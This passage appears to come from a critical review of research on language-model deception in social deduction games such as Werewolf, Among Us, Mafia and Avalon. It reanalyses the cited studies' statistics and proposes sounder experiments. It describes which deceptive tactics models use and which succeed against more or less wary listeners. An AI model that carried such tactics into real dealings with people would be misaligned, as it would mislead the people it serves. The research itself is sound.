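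The researchers checked whether a listener was right by comparing its judgement with the speaker's own label. Joshi calls this a weaker standard than a fact the game records, and the counts for each role show how weak it is.

| Role | Statements | Speaker called it deceptive | Average suspicion from listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | 150 | 71% | 47.9% |
| Werewolf | 74 | 76% | 53.3% |
| Seer | 61 | 74% | 55.1% |
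| Doctor | 39 | 69% | 60.8% |

Villagers have no secret role to hide, but they labeled their own statements deceptive almost as often as werewolves did. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to villagers admitting that they hedged and left things out. Even if that is right, the label can't be used to tell when a werewolf is lying, because both roles use it about equally often.

The counts also don't match the headline figures. The werewolves' rate is 76% in the counts, not 31%, and the counts cover 324 statements, compared with 7,320 in the abstract. At the reported average of 32.4 statements a game, 324 would come from ten games. Listeners were right in 972 of the 1,711 judgements in the results table (57%). Calling every statement deceptive would have been right 72% of the time. Listeners flagged as deceptive 57% of the statements that speakers called deceptive and 44% of those that speakers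 called honest, so they could barely tell the two apart.

The players' roles are a better standard because the game records them, but results measured against roles also conflict. In one analysis, average suspicion of werewolves rose from 52% to 62% over the game, while suspicion of villagers stayed near 45%. In another, villagers ended the game with 46.0% suspicion of werewolves and 53.7% suspicion of the seer, who is on their side. The second result fits better with the werewolves' many wins. Human listeners are a weak baseline for catching lies, judging by how few the players in CICERO's games caught.

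*Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) describes a way to label deception without relying on self-reports. A language model checks each statement in recorded games of One Night Ultimate Werewolf against the rules, the roles and the night's actions, and decides whether it was deceptive given what the speaker privately knew at that moment. A Robber who has swapped cards and denies it counts as deceptive, regardless of how he would describe himself. The model's labels agreed with human ones 96.6% of the time. The method should work less well for a remark such as "Kim seems nervous", which can't be checked against the game record.

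### Vague talk and outright lies

Deceivers may not need to say anything false. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski and Weninger, 2026) covers 1,100 games of a text version of Among Us, all played by copies of Meta's Llama 3.2. Most players are crewmates who do small tasks around a map, while a few impostors secretly kill them. When somebody reports a body, the survivors meet, speak in three rounds and vote on whom to eject.

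The researchers used Google's Gemini to sort the players' messages into three kinds of deception. Falsification is stating something false, as when an impostor who killed someone in another room claims to have been in the medical bay. Concealment is leaving out a relevant fact. Equivocation is vague talk that misleads while staying technically true, such as admitting to having been near a room without really seeing what happened. Gemini labeled 91.2% of the messages equivocation, 2.2% falsification and 0.7% concealment, and couldn't classify the rest.

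Milkowski and Weninger suggest that training language models to avoid stating falsehoods pushes them towards vagueness. This is plausible, but they tested one model and didn't vary its training. The coding scheme may also explain much of the result, because it has no category for honest speech. In a separate analysis, 98% of messages were requests or proposals, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", which are neither true nor false. If Gemini had to label such a message as one of three kinds of deception or as uninterpretable, equivocation was the obvious choice. Crewmates' messages seem to have been coded the same way, and most of them were also labelled equivocation. The 91.2% may therefore be mostly ordinary talk.

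Equivocation was more frequent in games with more ejections (a correlation of 0.56), which Milkowski and Weninger interpret as impostors becoming more evasive under pressure. But games with more ejections also have more meetings, and so more messages of every kind. None of the three forms of deception predicted who won.

By the speakers' own labels, outright lies also look rare in *WOLF*. In one count, speakers called 284 statements deceptive, of which 129 were omissions and 28 were fabrications. Listeners flagged 40.1% of fabrications, 51.4% of honest statements and 57.5% of omissions. These rates contradict Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion that listeners tend to miss omissions and notice fabrications.

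Other models lied more readily in another version of the game. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built Among Us inside Minecraft, where agents see their surroundings and move around. Two of the researchers read 48 game logs and listed 23 kinds of deceptive act by imposters. Eight kinds were specific false claims, such as invented alibis and false eyewitness reports, and only two were equivocation. The models that won most often as imposters relied either on behaving like ordinary crewmates or on making false claims. Some imposters' prompts included worked examples of deceptive tactics, which may have encouraged them to lie.

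False claims would be better evidence of belief tracking than vague ones. An impostor who falsely claims to have been in the medical bay can be contradicted by anyone who was there, so it helps to know who saw what. A vague claim, such as having been around but not noticed much, is fairly safe whatever the others saw. If models mostly equivocate, their statements are weak evidence of whether they track their listeners' beliefs.

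### Picking out the deceiver

Another way to measure deception is to ask an outside reader to find the deceivers. For *Hidden in Plain Text*, Kao, Vats and Davis gave GPT-4-Turbo transcripts of Mafia games with the roles removed and asked it to name the two Mafia players. They compared 35 games played by copies of GPT-4o with 28 played by people recruited online. GPT-4-Turbo correctly named at least one Mafia player in 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones, and both players in 8.1% and 12.6%, respectively. The researchers conclude that language models are better than people at this kind of deception.

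The evidence is thin. The percentages come from 111 model transcripts and 87 human ones, but these transcripts cover only 63 games, cut off after different days. Even if every transcript were independent, a gap of 6 points would be well within chance. The human games also had slightly fewer players on average, so a random guess would name a Mafia player 40.3% of the time in the human games and 37.8% in the model games, which accounts for about 2.5 points of the gap. After four days, the reader did better on the model games (78%) than on the human ones (62.5%), though only nine model games and eight human ones lasted that long.

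The model transcripts were also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words per game, compared with about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues considered whether long transcripts overwhelmed the reader, but rejected this because the reader guessed better when it saw more days. But more days also bring more votes and deaths to reason from, so the reader could guess better overall even if the extra words made suspicious remarks harder to spot.

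*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* uses a simplified Mafia with four players: a mafioso, a detective and two villagers. On the only night, the mafioso kills a random villager and the detective always learns who the mafioso is. The three survivors then speak twice each and vote. Typically the detective accuses the mafioso, the mafioso accuses the detective in return, and the outcome depends on which of them the remaining villager believes.

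Costa and Vicente, who designed the game, ran 14,000 games among ten models and fitted the results with the formula

logit(p) = v · (m − d)

In this formula, p is the probability that the mafioso wins, m is how well the mafioso's model deceives, d is how well the detective's model conveys the truth, and v is how sensitive the villager's model is to the difference. For model combinations not used to fit the formula, its error was 76.6% lower than that of always predicting a 50% chance.

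The parameter v is called the ability to detect deception, but a higher v makes a villager more likely to follow the stronger speaker, even when that speaker is the liar. If m − d is −1, raising v from 1 to 2 lowers the mafioso's chance from 27% to 12%, but if m − d is 0.5, the same change raises it from 62% to 73%. The formula has no term for epistemic vigilance, which would mean resisting a persuasive liar.

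As villagers, Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 only 50.6%, about what a coin toss would give. In one sample game, Claude Sonnet 4 said it was "leaning toward believing Diana", the detective, and then voted against her.

In 69.9% of games where Llama 3.1 8B played the detective, it never revealed its role, so some mafiosi had no accuser to answer. Detectives also did 7.1 percentage points better when they spoke last. A deceiver could benefit from a silent detective or a favorable speaking order without knowing anything about what the villager believed.

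### What one accusation does to a listener

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang et al., 2026) measured the effect of single messages. The researchers began with 200 finished games of seven-player Werewolf between language models. Claude Opus 4.6 marked 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright, and it agreed with human annotators on 144 of 150 sampled cases. For each message, the researchers picked one or two surviving players on the village side and reconstructed what each knew at that moment. They then put other models in that player's place, using 40 configurations of open-weight models.

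Suppose Lee is a villager, Kim is a werewolf whom Lee trusts, and Omar is innocent. The model playing Lee reads the game so far and rates Kim and Omar from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), giving Kim −2 and Omar 0. It then sees these ratings again, along with a new message in which Kim says Omar is a werewolf. It reports how much its view of each has changed, again from −3 to +3. If it answers +1 for Omar and −1 for Kim, the accusation has made it more suspicious of an innocent player and more trusting of the werewolf.

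Across the 40 configurations, an accusation from a trusted werewolf raised suspicion of the target by 0.96 on average and lowered suspicion of the werewolf by 0.52. An accusation from a trusted village-side player raised suspicion of the target by 0.94.

Yang and colleagues take the similarity between 0.96 and 0.94 as a sign that models accept what a trusted player tells them without considering that the player may be lying. The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the listener can't see who is a werewolf. Even an ideal listener would respond in the same way to two accusers it trusted equally, if their messages were equally convincing. The responses to distrusted accusers are more informative. When a distrusted werewolf accused someone, the models on average still became more suspicious of the target and less suspicious of the werewolf, each by 0.14.

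Larger models were better at resisting accusations from players they distrusted. Yang and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on six leading closed models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how much a werewolf's message changed the listener's suspicion of its target, grouped by what the listener already thought of the werewolf. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

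| Listener | Werewolf trusted | Neutral | Werewolf distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 5 to 9 | 1.18 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| 10 to 29 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 30 or more | 1.00 | 0.60 | −0.12 |
| Six closed models | 0.81 | 0.05 | −0.62 |

By these figures, second-order beliefs would help a deceiver against the closed models but not against the smallest ones. Suppose a werewolf is considering accusing Omar in front of one listener, who is equally likely to trust or distrust it. Against the smallest models, accusing raises suspicion of Omar by 0.51 on average, and knowing whether the listener trusts the werewolf would change nothing because accusing works either way. Against the closed models, accusing regardless of trust raises suspicion by only about 0.10 on average, because a distrusting listener's suspicion of Omar falls almost as much as a trusting listener's rises.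 A werewolf that accused only when the listener trusted it would average about 0.41.

The calculation leaves out how suspicious other players are of the werewolf, which makes a blind accusation even riskier. After a werewolf made a direct accusation, the closed models' suspicion of the werewolf rose by 0.50 on average, while the open-weight models' suspicion fell by 0.34.

This supports the vigilance argument, with some reservations. The six closed models are a small sample, and the messages came from open-weight models that weren't trying to persuade these particular listeners. Better deceivers might write accusations that persuade even a listener who distrusts them. Giving the model its earlier ratings may have made it stick to them. In a real game, a werewolf speaks to everyone at once, so an accusation that persuades Lee may expose the werewolf to someone else.

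### Asking what a suspect wants you to believe

Saad and colleagues train a listener to think about the speaker's purpose. Each game in AVCORP, their Avalon collection, has an Investigator, a Good player who writes out its reasoning after every round. For each of the other four players, it finds the best explanation of their behaviour if they are Good and the best if they are Evil. It then rates its suspicion of the player on a five-level scale and notes what the player seems to believe. If the suspicion is strong or extreme, it also works out what the player wants the Investigator to believe, and why. Finally, it makes a public statement and names its suspects.

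In one example, a two-player quest fails. One Evil player deflects an accusation, and the other boasts about how well they would lead the next quest. The Investigator strongly suspects the player who deflected, and infers that this player hopes to delay an accusation by keeping things unclear.

At the end of the game, the written reasoning named both Evil players in 233 of the 250 games (93.2%), compared with the 16.7% expected from choosing two of the four candidates at random. GPT-5.4 wrote two versions of the reasoning for each round without access to the roles. When both versions met all the criteria (79.1% of pairs), a judge model that knew the roles chose between them and favoured the one closer to the truth. The 93.2% is therefore partly the result of selection. This bias may be small, because two people who didn't know the roles almost always made the same choice as the judge in a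 blind check of 100 pairs.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 225 of the games and tested it on the other 25. The best version named both Evil players in 18 of them, up from 6 or 12 before training, depending on the prompt. Claude Opus 5.5 also got 18, GPT-5.6 Sol 16, Gemini 3.1 Pro 14 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 12. With only 25 games, a lead of two means little.

The gains were less clear on 20 games that people had played. Trained versions identified Evil players better from round to round, with F-scores of 0.53 to 0.60 compared with 0.43 to 0.46 before training. But their final verdicts were exactly right in 20% to 47% of games, while the untrained model's were exactly right in 20% or 40%, depending on the prompt.

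It's unclear how much the question about the suspect's purpose contributed, because every trained version learned to write the whole chain of reasoning and both sets of training rewards scored its second-order part. A version that skipped only that step would show whether it helps. The Investigator also asks the question late, once it already strongly suspects a player. It never asks what a trusted player wants it to believe, although the accusation experiments suggest that trusted players do the most damage.

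AVCORP can't show whether belief tracking helps deceivers against such a listener, because its deceivers weren't trying to win and the Investigator's conclusions couldn't make them lose. The researchers fixed the outcome of each quest in advance. A language model then wrote each Evil player's lines from an assigned tactic, such as fabrication or misleading emphasis, and an assigned level of skill.

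### Belief models against wary listeners

If the vigilance argument is right, a belief model should help a deceiver more against wary listeners than against credulous ones. A search found no study that tests this directly, though some come close. Wang and colleagues had evil players in Avalon think about their listeners, but they didn't measure how wary those listeners were, and the evil side seemed to gain mainly from writing a second draft.

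Ahn and colleagues come closer in design. Their imposters' memory was either a rolling record of recent steps or a set of beliefs about each player that a separate language model updated at every step. They varied the crewmates' memory in the same way, so some belief-tracking imposters faced belief-tracking crewmates. They ran 192 matches with GPT-4.1-mini or Qwen3.6-27B as players.

The paper reports that each part of the agent varied in this experiment, including memory, had a setting that raised the imposters' win rate. But each part had only two settings, and one will almost always come out ahead. Each memory setting had 96 matches, so a gap of about 7 percentage points could easily arise by chance. The crewmates are also hard to compare, because those with belief-tracking memory planned one step at a time, while the others followed a long-term strategy. If one group was harder to fool,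 either the memory or the planning could explain it.

The prediction concerns how much more belief tracking helps imposters against one kind of crewmate than against the other. With 48 matches in each of the four combinations, this difference would have to be about 40 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

A better test would run the experiment proposed for MafiaScope against both wary and credulous villagers. In that experiment, deceivers get either real reports about themselves or reports from another game. If the real reports raised the deceivers' win rate by 20 percentage points against wary villagers and not at all against credulous ones, detecting this difference would take about 200 games in each of the four groups. Measuring changes in suspicion after each message, as Yang and colleagues do, would probably take fewer games.

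The credulous and wary villagers should be the same model, with only the wary ones instructed to work out, before each vote, what every speaker wants them to believe, including the speakers they trust. If small models played the credulous villagers and large ones the wary villagers, the two groups would differ in much more than vigilance. The researcher would also need to check that the instruction makes the villagers more discerning, because even a deceiver who understood their minds perfectly would struggle to persuade villagers who distrusted everyone.

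## Adding a player who wants to be suspected

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager who asks what each speaker wants the others to believe will mostly vote the same way as one who never asks, even though asking should make him harder to fool. Only the werewolves win by misleading the village, so a player who dodges questions or contradicts himself is probably a werewolf. A careful reader of motives would therefore vote out whoever looks most suspicious, and so would a player who only follows such cues. Avni Mittal's *Triadic Werewolf* calls this the "cue-sufficiency problem", because a model can score well on cues alone.

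*Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* points out that tests on animals have the same problem, because a rule such as "people approach what they face with open eyes" can produce the same behaviour as an understanding of what people see. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs a situation where they lead to different choices.

Mittal adds a Jester, who wins only by being voted out. Human players have long used this role, and *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* gives the rules for the Tanner, the version in One Night Ultimate Werewolf. With a Jester in the game, the most suspicious player may be a werewolf whom the village should exile or a Jester whom it should leave alone.

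### Ten players with three goals

Each game has six villagers, a Doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, with one language model playing every role. Mittal reuses the game engine from *WOLF* but drops the seer, whose checks would give the villagers a reliable way to find werewolves. The village and the werewolves win in the usual ways, except that the werewolves have to equal the other survivors in number without counting the Jester. If the Jester is exiled, the game ends and everyone else loses, and every role's instructions include a warning about this.

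During the day, players bid for the chance to speak, then vote openly and give a reason. Anyone who received a vote may answer, and a final vote follows. A player is exiled if more than half of the living players vote for it.

After every public statement, the listeners update their suspicion of the speaker using Agarwal and colleagues' rule, which weights the latest rating at 0.7 and the old score at 0.3. The last remark therefore counts for 70% of the score and the one before it for 21%, so a Jester must keep sounding guilty until the vote to keep a high score.

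The score measures how suspicious a player seems, but not which role the listener suspects. A listener who thinks the Jester is a werewolf may give the same score as one who recognises the Jester, although the first will probably vote to exile the Jester and the second shouldn't.

### One vote from three seats

Suppose the werewolves killed a villager on the first night, which leaves nine players, so exiling someone takes five votes. Kim is the Jester, Lee and Omar are the werewolves, and Frank is a villager. Kim, Lee and Omar all have suspicion scores of about 0.75, and nobody else is above 0.40.

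Frank can guess that one of the three is the Jester, but not which. If they look alike to him, each is a werewolf with probability 2/3. If the village exiles nobody, the werewolves get another kill. Voting for one of the three is therefore reasonable, however hard he thinks about motives. If the village exiles them in random order, it wins only when both werewolves go before Kim, which has probability 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. To do better, Frank needs to find a difference in behavior between a bad liar and a player who imitates one. He might look at whom they defend, since Lee has a partner to protect and Kim doesn't.

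Lee knows that Omar is his partner, so he also knows that Kim isn't a werewolf. She is either the Jester or one of the six remaining players on the village side who happens to look bad. If a Jester looks this suspicious 80% of the time and an innocent player 10% of the time, the odds that Kim is the Jester are 0.8 to 0.6, a probability of about 57%. Helping to exile her would probably make Lee lose immediately, so he should push the village towards Frank. If both werewolves vote against Kim, three village votes are enough to exile her, but without them it takes five of the six, unless she votes for herself.

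Kim has to make the villagers think that she is a werewolf. The werewolves know that she isn't, so she has to make them think that she is a clumsy villager. This makes the Jester a promising role for testing belief tracking, because Kim could not tell from a single estimate of how suspicious she looks whether the werewolves had recognised her as the Jester.

### Who won

Over 60 games, the Jester won 55%, the villagers 37% and the werewolves 8%. The paper's abstract gives the Jester's win rate as 60–70%, but only four of the six groups were in that range. Counts in the table are out of ten games. The "lessons" column shows whether the Jester could read notes from its earlier games, and the last column counts games in which the werewolves helped to vote the Jester out on the first day.

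| Model | Lessons | Jester won | Villagers won | Werewolves won | Werewolves helped exile Jester on day one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 7 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | 6 | 3 | 1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | No | 3 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Yes | 7 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The counts are higher for two of the models when they include failed first-day votes for the Jester, at 20–30% of games for DeepSeek and 30–50% for Llama.

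Mittal also counts it as self-sabotage when werewolves kill the Jester at night, which happened in 12 games that the villagers went on to win. This seems too harsh. The werewolves' instructions allow the kill, and although it uses up a turn that would have brought them closer to winning, it also removes one of the two ways they can lose.

The night kills may also explain why GPT-4.1's Jester said nothing in the seven games it lost. According to the survival figures, it was never alive at the end of a game, so the werewolves must have killed it in all seven, and a player who dies on the first night never gets to bid for a turn to speak. Mittal instead thinks the Jester bid too low to get a turn. If it did die on the first night each time, GPT-4.1's players exiled the Jester on the first day in all 13 games in which it lived to speak.

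If the Jester and the werewolves had looked equally suspicious, the village would have voted out the Jester first in only about a third of those games. Something about the Jester attracted votes more reliably than the werewolves did. It could have been the name, because the player with the same name was the Jester in every game of a group. Mittal therefore reran GPT-4.1 with randomly assigned roles. The Jester won 20 of 32 games without lessons, close to the two thirds expected if the village picks among three equal suspects, and 28 of 30 with lessons. In the games with lessons, villagers might have done better by voting for the second most suspicious player instead of the first.

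### The game without the Jester

To test whether the Jester caused the villagers' losses, Mittal replaced it with another villager in GPT-4.1's games. The villagers won all 11 of these games, but only 35% of comparable games with a Jester, which fits 9 wins in 26. The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. A separate table gives 28% of 32 games for the same condition, which would also be 9 wins, so the two tables may cover different stages of one batch.

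Mittal concludes that GPT-4.1 wins the ordinary game by following cues, and that the drop measures how much reasoning about motives it lacks. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't follow. Villagers who reasoned perfectly but had no evidence to separate a Jester from a werewolf would also have fallen from 100% to about 33%, because they would have been choosing at random among three equally suspicious players.

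The paper tests once whether such evidence existed. DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 finished games from the position of each surviving player and guessed everyone's role. It identified the Jester 25.1% of the time. Assigning roles at random in the right numbers would have identified the Jester about one time in nine, because there is only one Jester among ten players. Mittal treats 25.1% as chance because there are four roles. Whether it reflects a real ability depends on how often the model also called a werewolf the Jester, which the paper doesn't report.

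Players can also have an unusual motive that hardly shows in what they say. Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026), in *Even More Deception*, changed one player's goal in ordinary Werewolf but not its role. In some games, for example, a villager wanted only to survive, or secretly wanted the werewolves to win. They ran 30 games for each combination of model, role and goal. When they grouped the players' private reasoning by similarity, the groups largely matched the goals, but the goals were much harder to see in the public talk. A seer who wanted the werewolves to win lowered the village's win rate by as much as 57 percentage points. Villagers who missed such a traitor may have been bad at inferring motives, or the public talk may have given them too little evidence.

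The control also depends on werewolves who hide badly. GPT-4.1's werewolves lost every game without a Jester. In contrast, werewolves won 70 of the 100 eight-player games in *WOLF*, and about 29% of the games in which Fauchard and colleagues did not change any player's goal. When werewolves hide well, the most suspicious player is often innocent, so following cues isn't enough even without a Jester.

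### The lessons the Jester wrote

In the groups with lessons, the model that had played the Jester reviewed each game and wrote short notes about what to do, what to avoid and which tactics had worked. The next game's Jester read the growing list of notes in its instructions, and no other player's instructions changed. With DeepSeek and Llama, the Jester's extra wins reduced the villagers' wins, since the werewolves had almost none to lose.

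Mittal sorted the 141 lessons by order of theory of mind. A first-order lesson is a plain instruction, such as to use the opening questions to gauge the other players. A second-order lesson is about how others see the Jester, such as accusing several players in quick succession to seem erratic. A third-order lesson contrasts two ways of being seen, such as voting against the consensus to look like a werewolf and not like a villager. Third-order lessons made up 8 of DeepSeek's 52, 2 of GPT-4.1's 42 and none of Llama's 47. DeepSeek's Jester gained the most wins. Mittal infers that its lessons helped more because they captured how the three sides' goals conflict.

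The link between third-order lessons and wins is weak. DeepSeek's rise from three wins to seven could easily be chance (p = 0.18 by Fisher's exact test), and it is only two games more than Llama's gain. Llama gained without any third-order lessons, while GPT-4.1 had two and won one game fewer. With shuffled roles, GPT-4.1 gained 31 percentage points, and using that result would put the three models' gains in the same order as their third-order lessons. But three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six, and GPT-4.1's shuffled Jester had up to 29 earlier games to learn from, compared with at most nine in the main runs.

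If the lessons were responsible, the Jester should also have won more often as the list of lessons grew. DeepSeek's Jester won four of its first five games with lessons and three of its last five, and the list was still empty in the very first game. Llama's Jester went from two wins in the first five games to four in the last five, but it improved by the same amount without lessons, from one win to three.

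The paper describes the lessons as hand-coded, but a program sorted them by searching for words and phrases. Any lesson containing "appear" or "seem" counts as at least second-order, and any lesson containing "villager-aligned" counts as third-order, whatever else it contains. The program labelled one lesson first-order even though it advised GPT-4.1's Jester to amplify suspicion of players already under scrutiny, which is plainly about what others believe. When DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B relabelled the lessons, their agreement with the program was no better than chance. Both still found the largest share of third-order lessons in DeepSeek's list, then GPT-4.1's, then Llama's, so the ranking may be real even though the labels of particular lessons are unreliable.

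The Jester didn't have to discover the third-order idea either, because its instructions include "You must seem like a Werewolf, not a Jester". A lesson repeating this shows that the model kept the point in mind, perhaps without having learned anything from play. A better test would give DeepSeek's lessons to Llama's Jester, with and without the third-order ones. Mittal acknowledges not testing whether one model's lessons help another.

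### Did the Jester read minds, or did the others fail to?

The Jester's wins are poor evidence that it modelled anyone's mind. Its instructions call for behaviours such as small contradictions, weak defences and overreaction when accused, which a model can produce without estimating what anyone believes. Werewolves also drew about as much suspicion as the Jester in all six groups, with averages between 0.65 and 0.81, although they were trying to look innocent. These models seem to sound suspicious whenever they have something to hide, which could help a Jester win without any skill at shaping beliefs.

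The same model also played every seat, so the Jester could predict what would alarm the villagers from what would alarm itself. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* similarly suggests that an animal could deceive others by considering what it would have done in their place, without any idea of what they think. Games between different models would show whether the Jester can adjust to listeners unlike itself.

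Mittal also argues that the models don't reason about their opponents' incentives, on the grounds that each had a favourite kind of deception and used it in whatever role it played. When labelling their own statements, Jesters played by GPT-4.1 most often reported distorting facts, those played by DeepSeek inventing them, and those played by Llama misdirecting. But GPT-4.1's werewolves mostly reported misrepresenting their role or intentions. The self-reports are also weak evidence, because the question that produced them begins by reminding the speaker of its role. Werewolves called 91% to 100% of their statements deceptive and villagers at most 7%, so the models may partly have been answering according to their role. Each model's favourite type may likewise reflect how it labels its statements rather than how it lies.

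The werewolves' votes are the best evidence of a missing inference, because the werewolves knew that the Jester wasn't one of them and had been warned about voting for players who seem too suspicious. But a werewolf may have good reasons to vote with the crowd. In ordinary Werewolf, joining in against a non-werewolf who is under suspicion is almost always right. The attack prompts in *Strategy Adaptation in Large Language Model Werewolf Agents* (2025) advise players to use the momentum when an opponent is already under suspicion. Even Lee, who thinks Kim is probably the Jester, might vote for her if he is sure that five others will, because he has lost anyway if she is the Jester and avoids standing out if she is a villager.

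The paper doesn't report how many games had a majority made by the werewolves' votes, which would be needed to rule this out. It does report that the werewolves' votes for the Jester mostly disappeared within a few rounds, which Mittal reads as the werewolves recognising their mistake. But a game ends when the village exiles the Jester, so the later rounds come only from games in which that hadn't happened.

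A direct test would be to ask each werewolf privately, just before the vote, how likely each player is to be the Jester. If Lee cast the deciding vote against Kim after answering 10% for her, he would have failed to recognise her as the Jester, whereas an answer of 60% would mean that he suspected it but didn't act on his belief. Asking the villagers the same question would help to measure the Jester's skill. MultiMind uses a table to estimate how strongly each player suspects every other player of being a werewolf, and a second table could do the same for the Jester. A Jester that tracked beliefs should be able to predict both tables and change its behaviour when the werewolves, but not the villagers, began to recognise it.

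All three models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones might spot the Jester more often. The leading closed models of 2026, for example, resist accusations from players they distrust much better than small models do. But *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (Lupu, Willi and Foerster, 2025), which uses a word game to test how well models reason about one another, found that the leading reasoning models of that time did significantly worse than older models on some of its theory-of-mind tasks.
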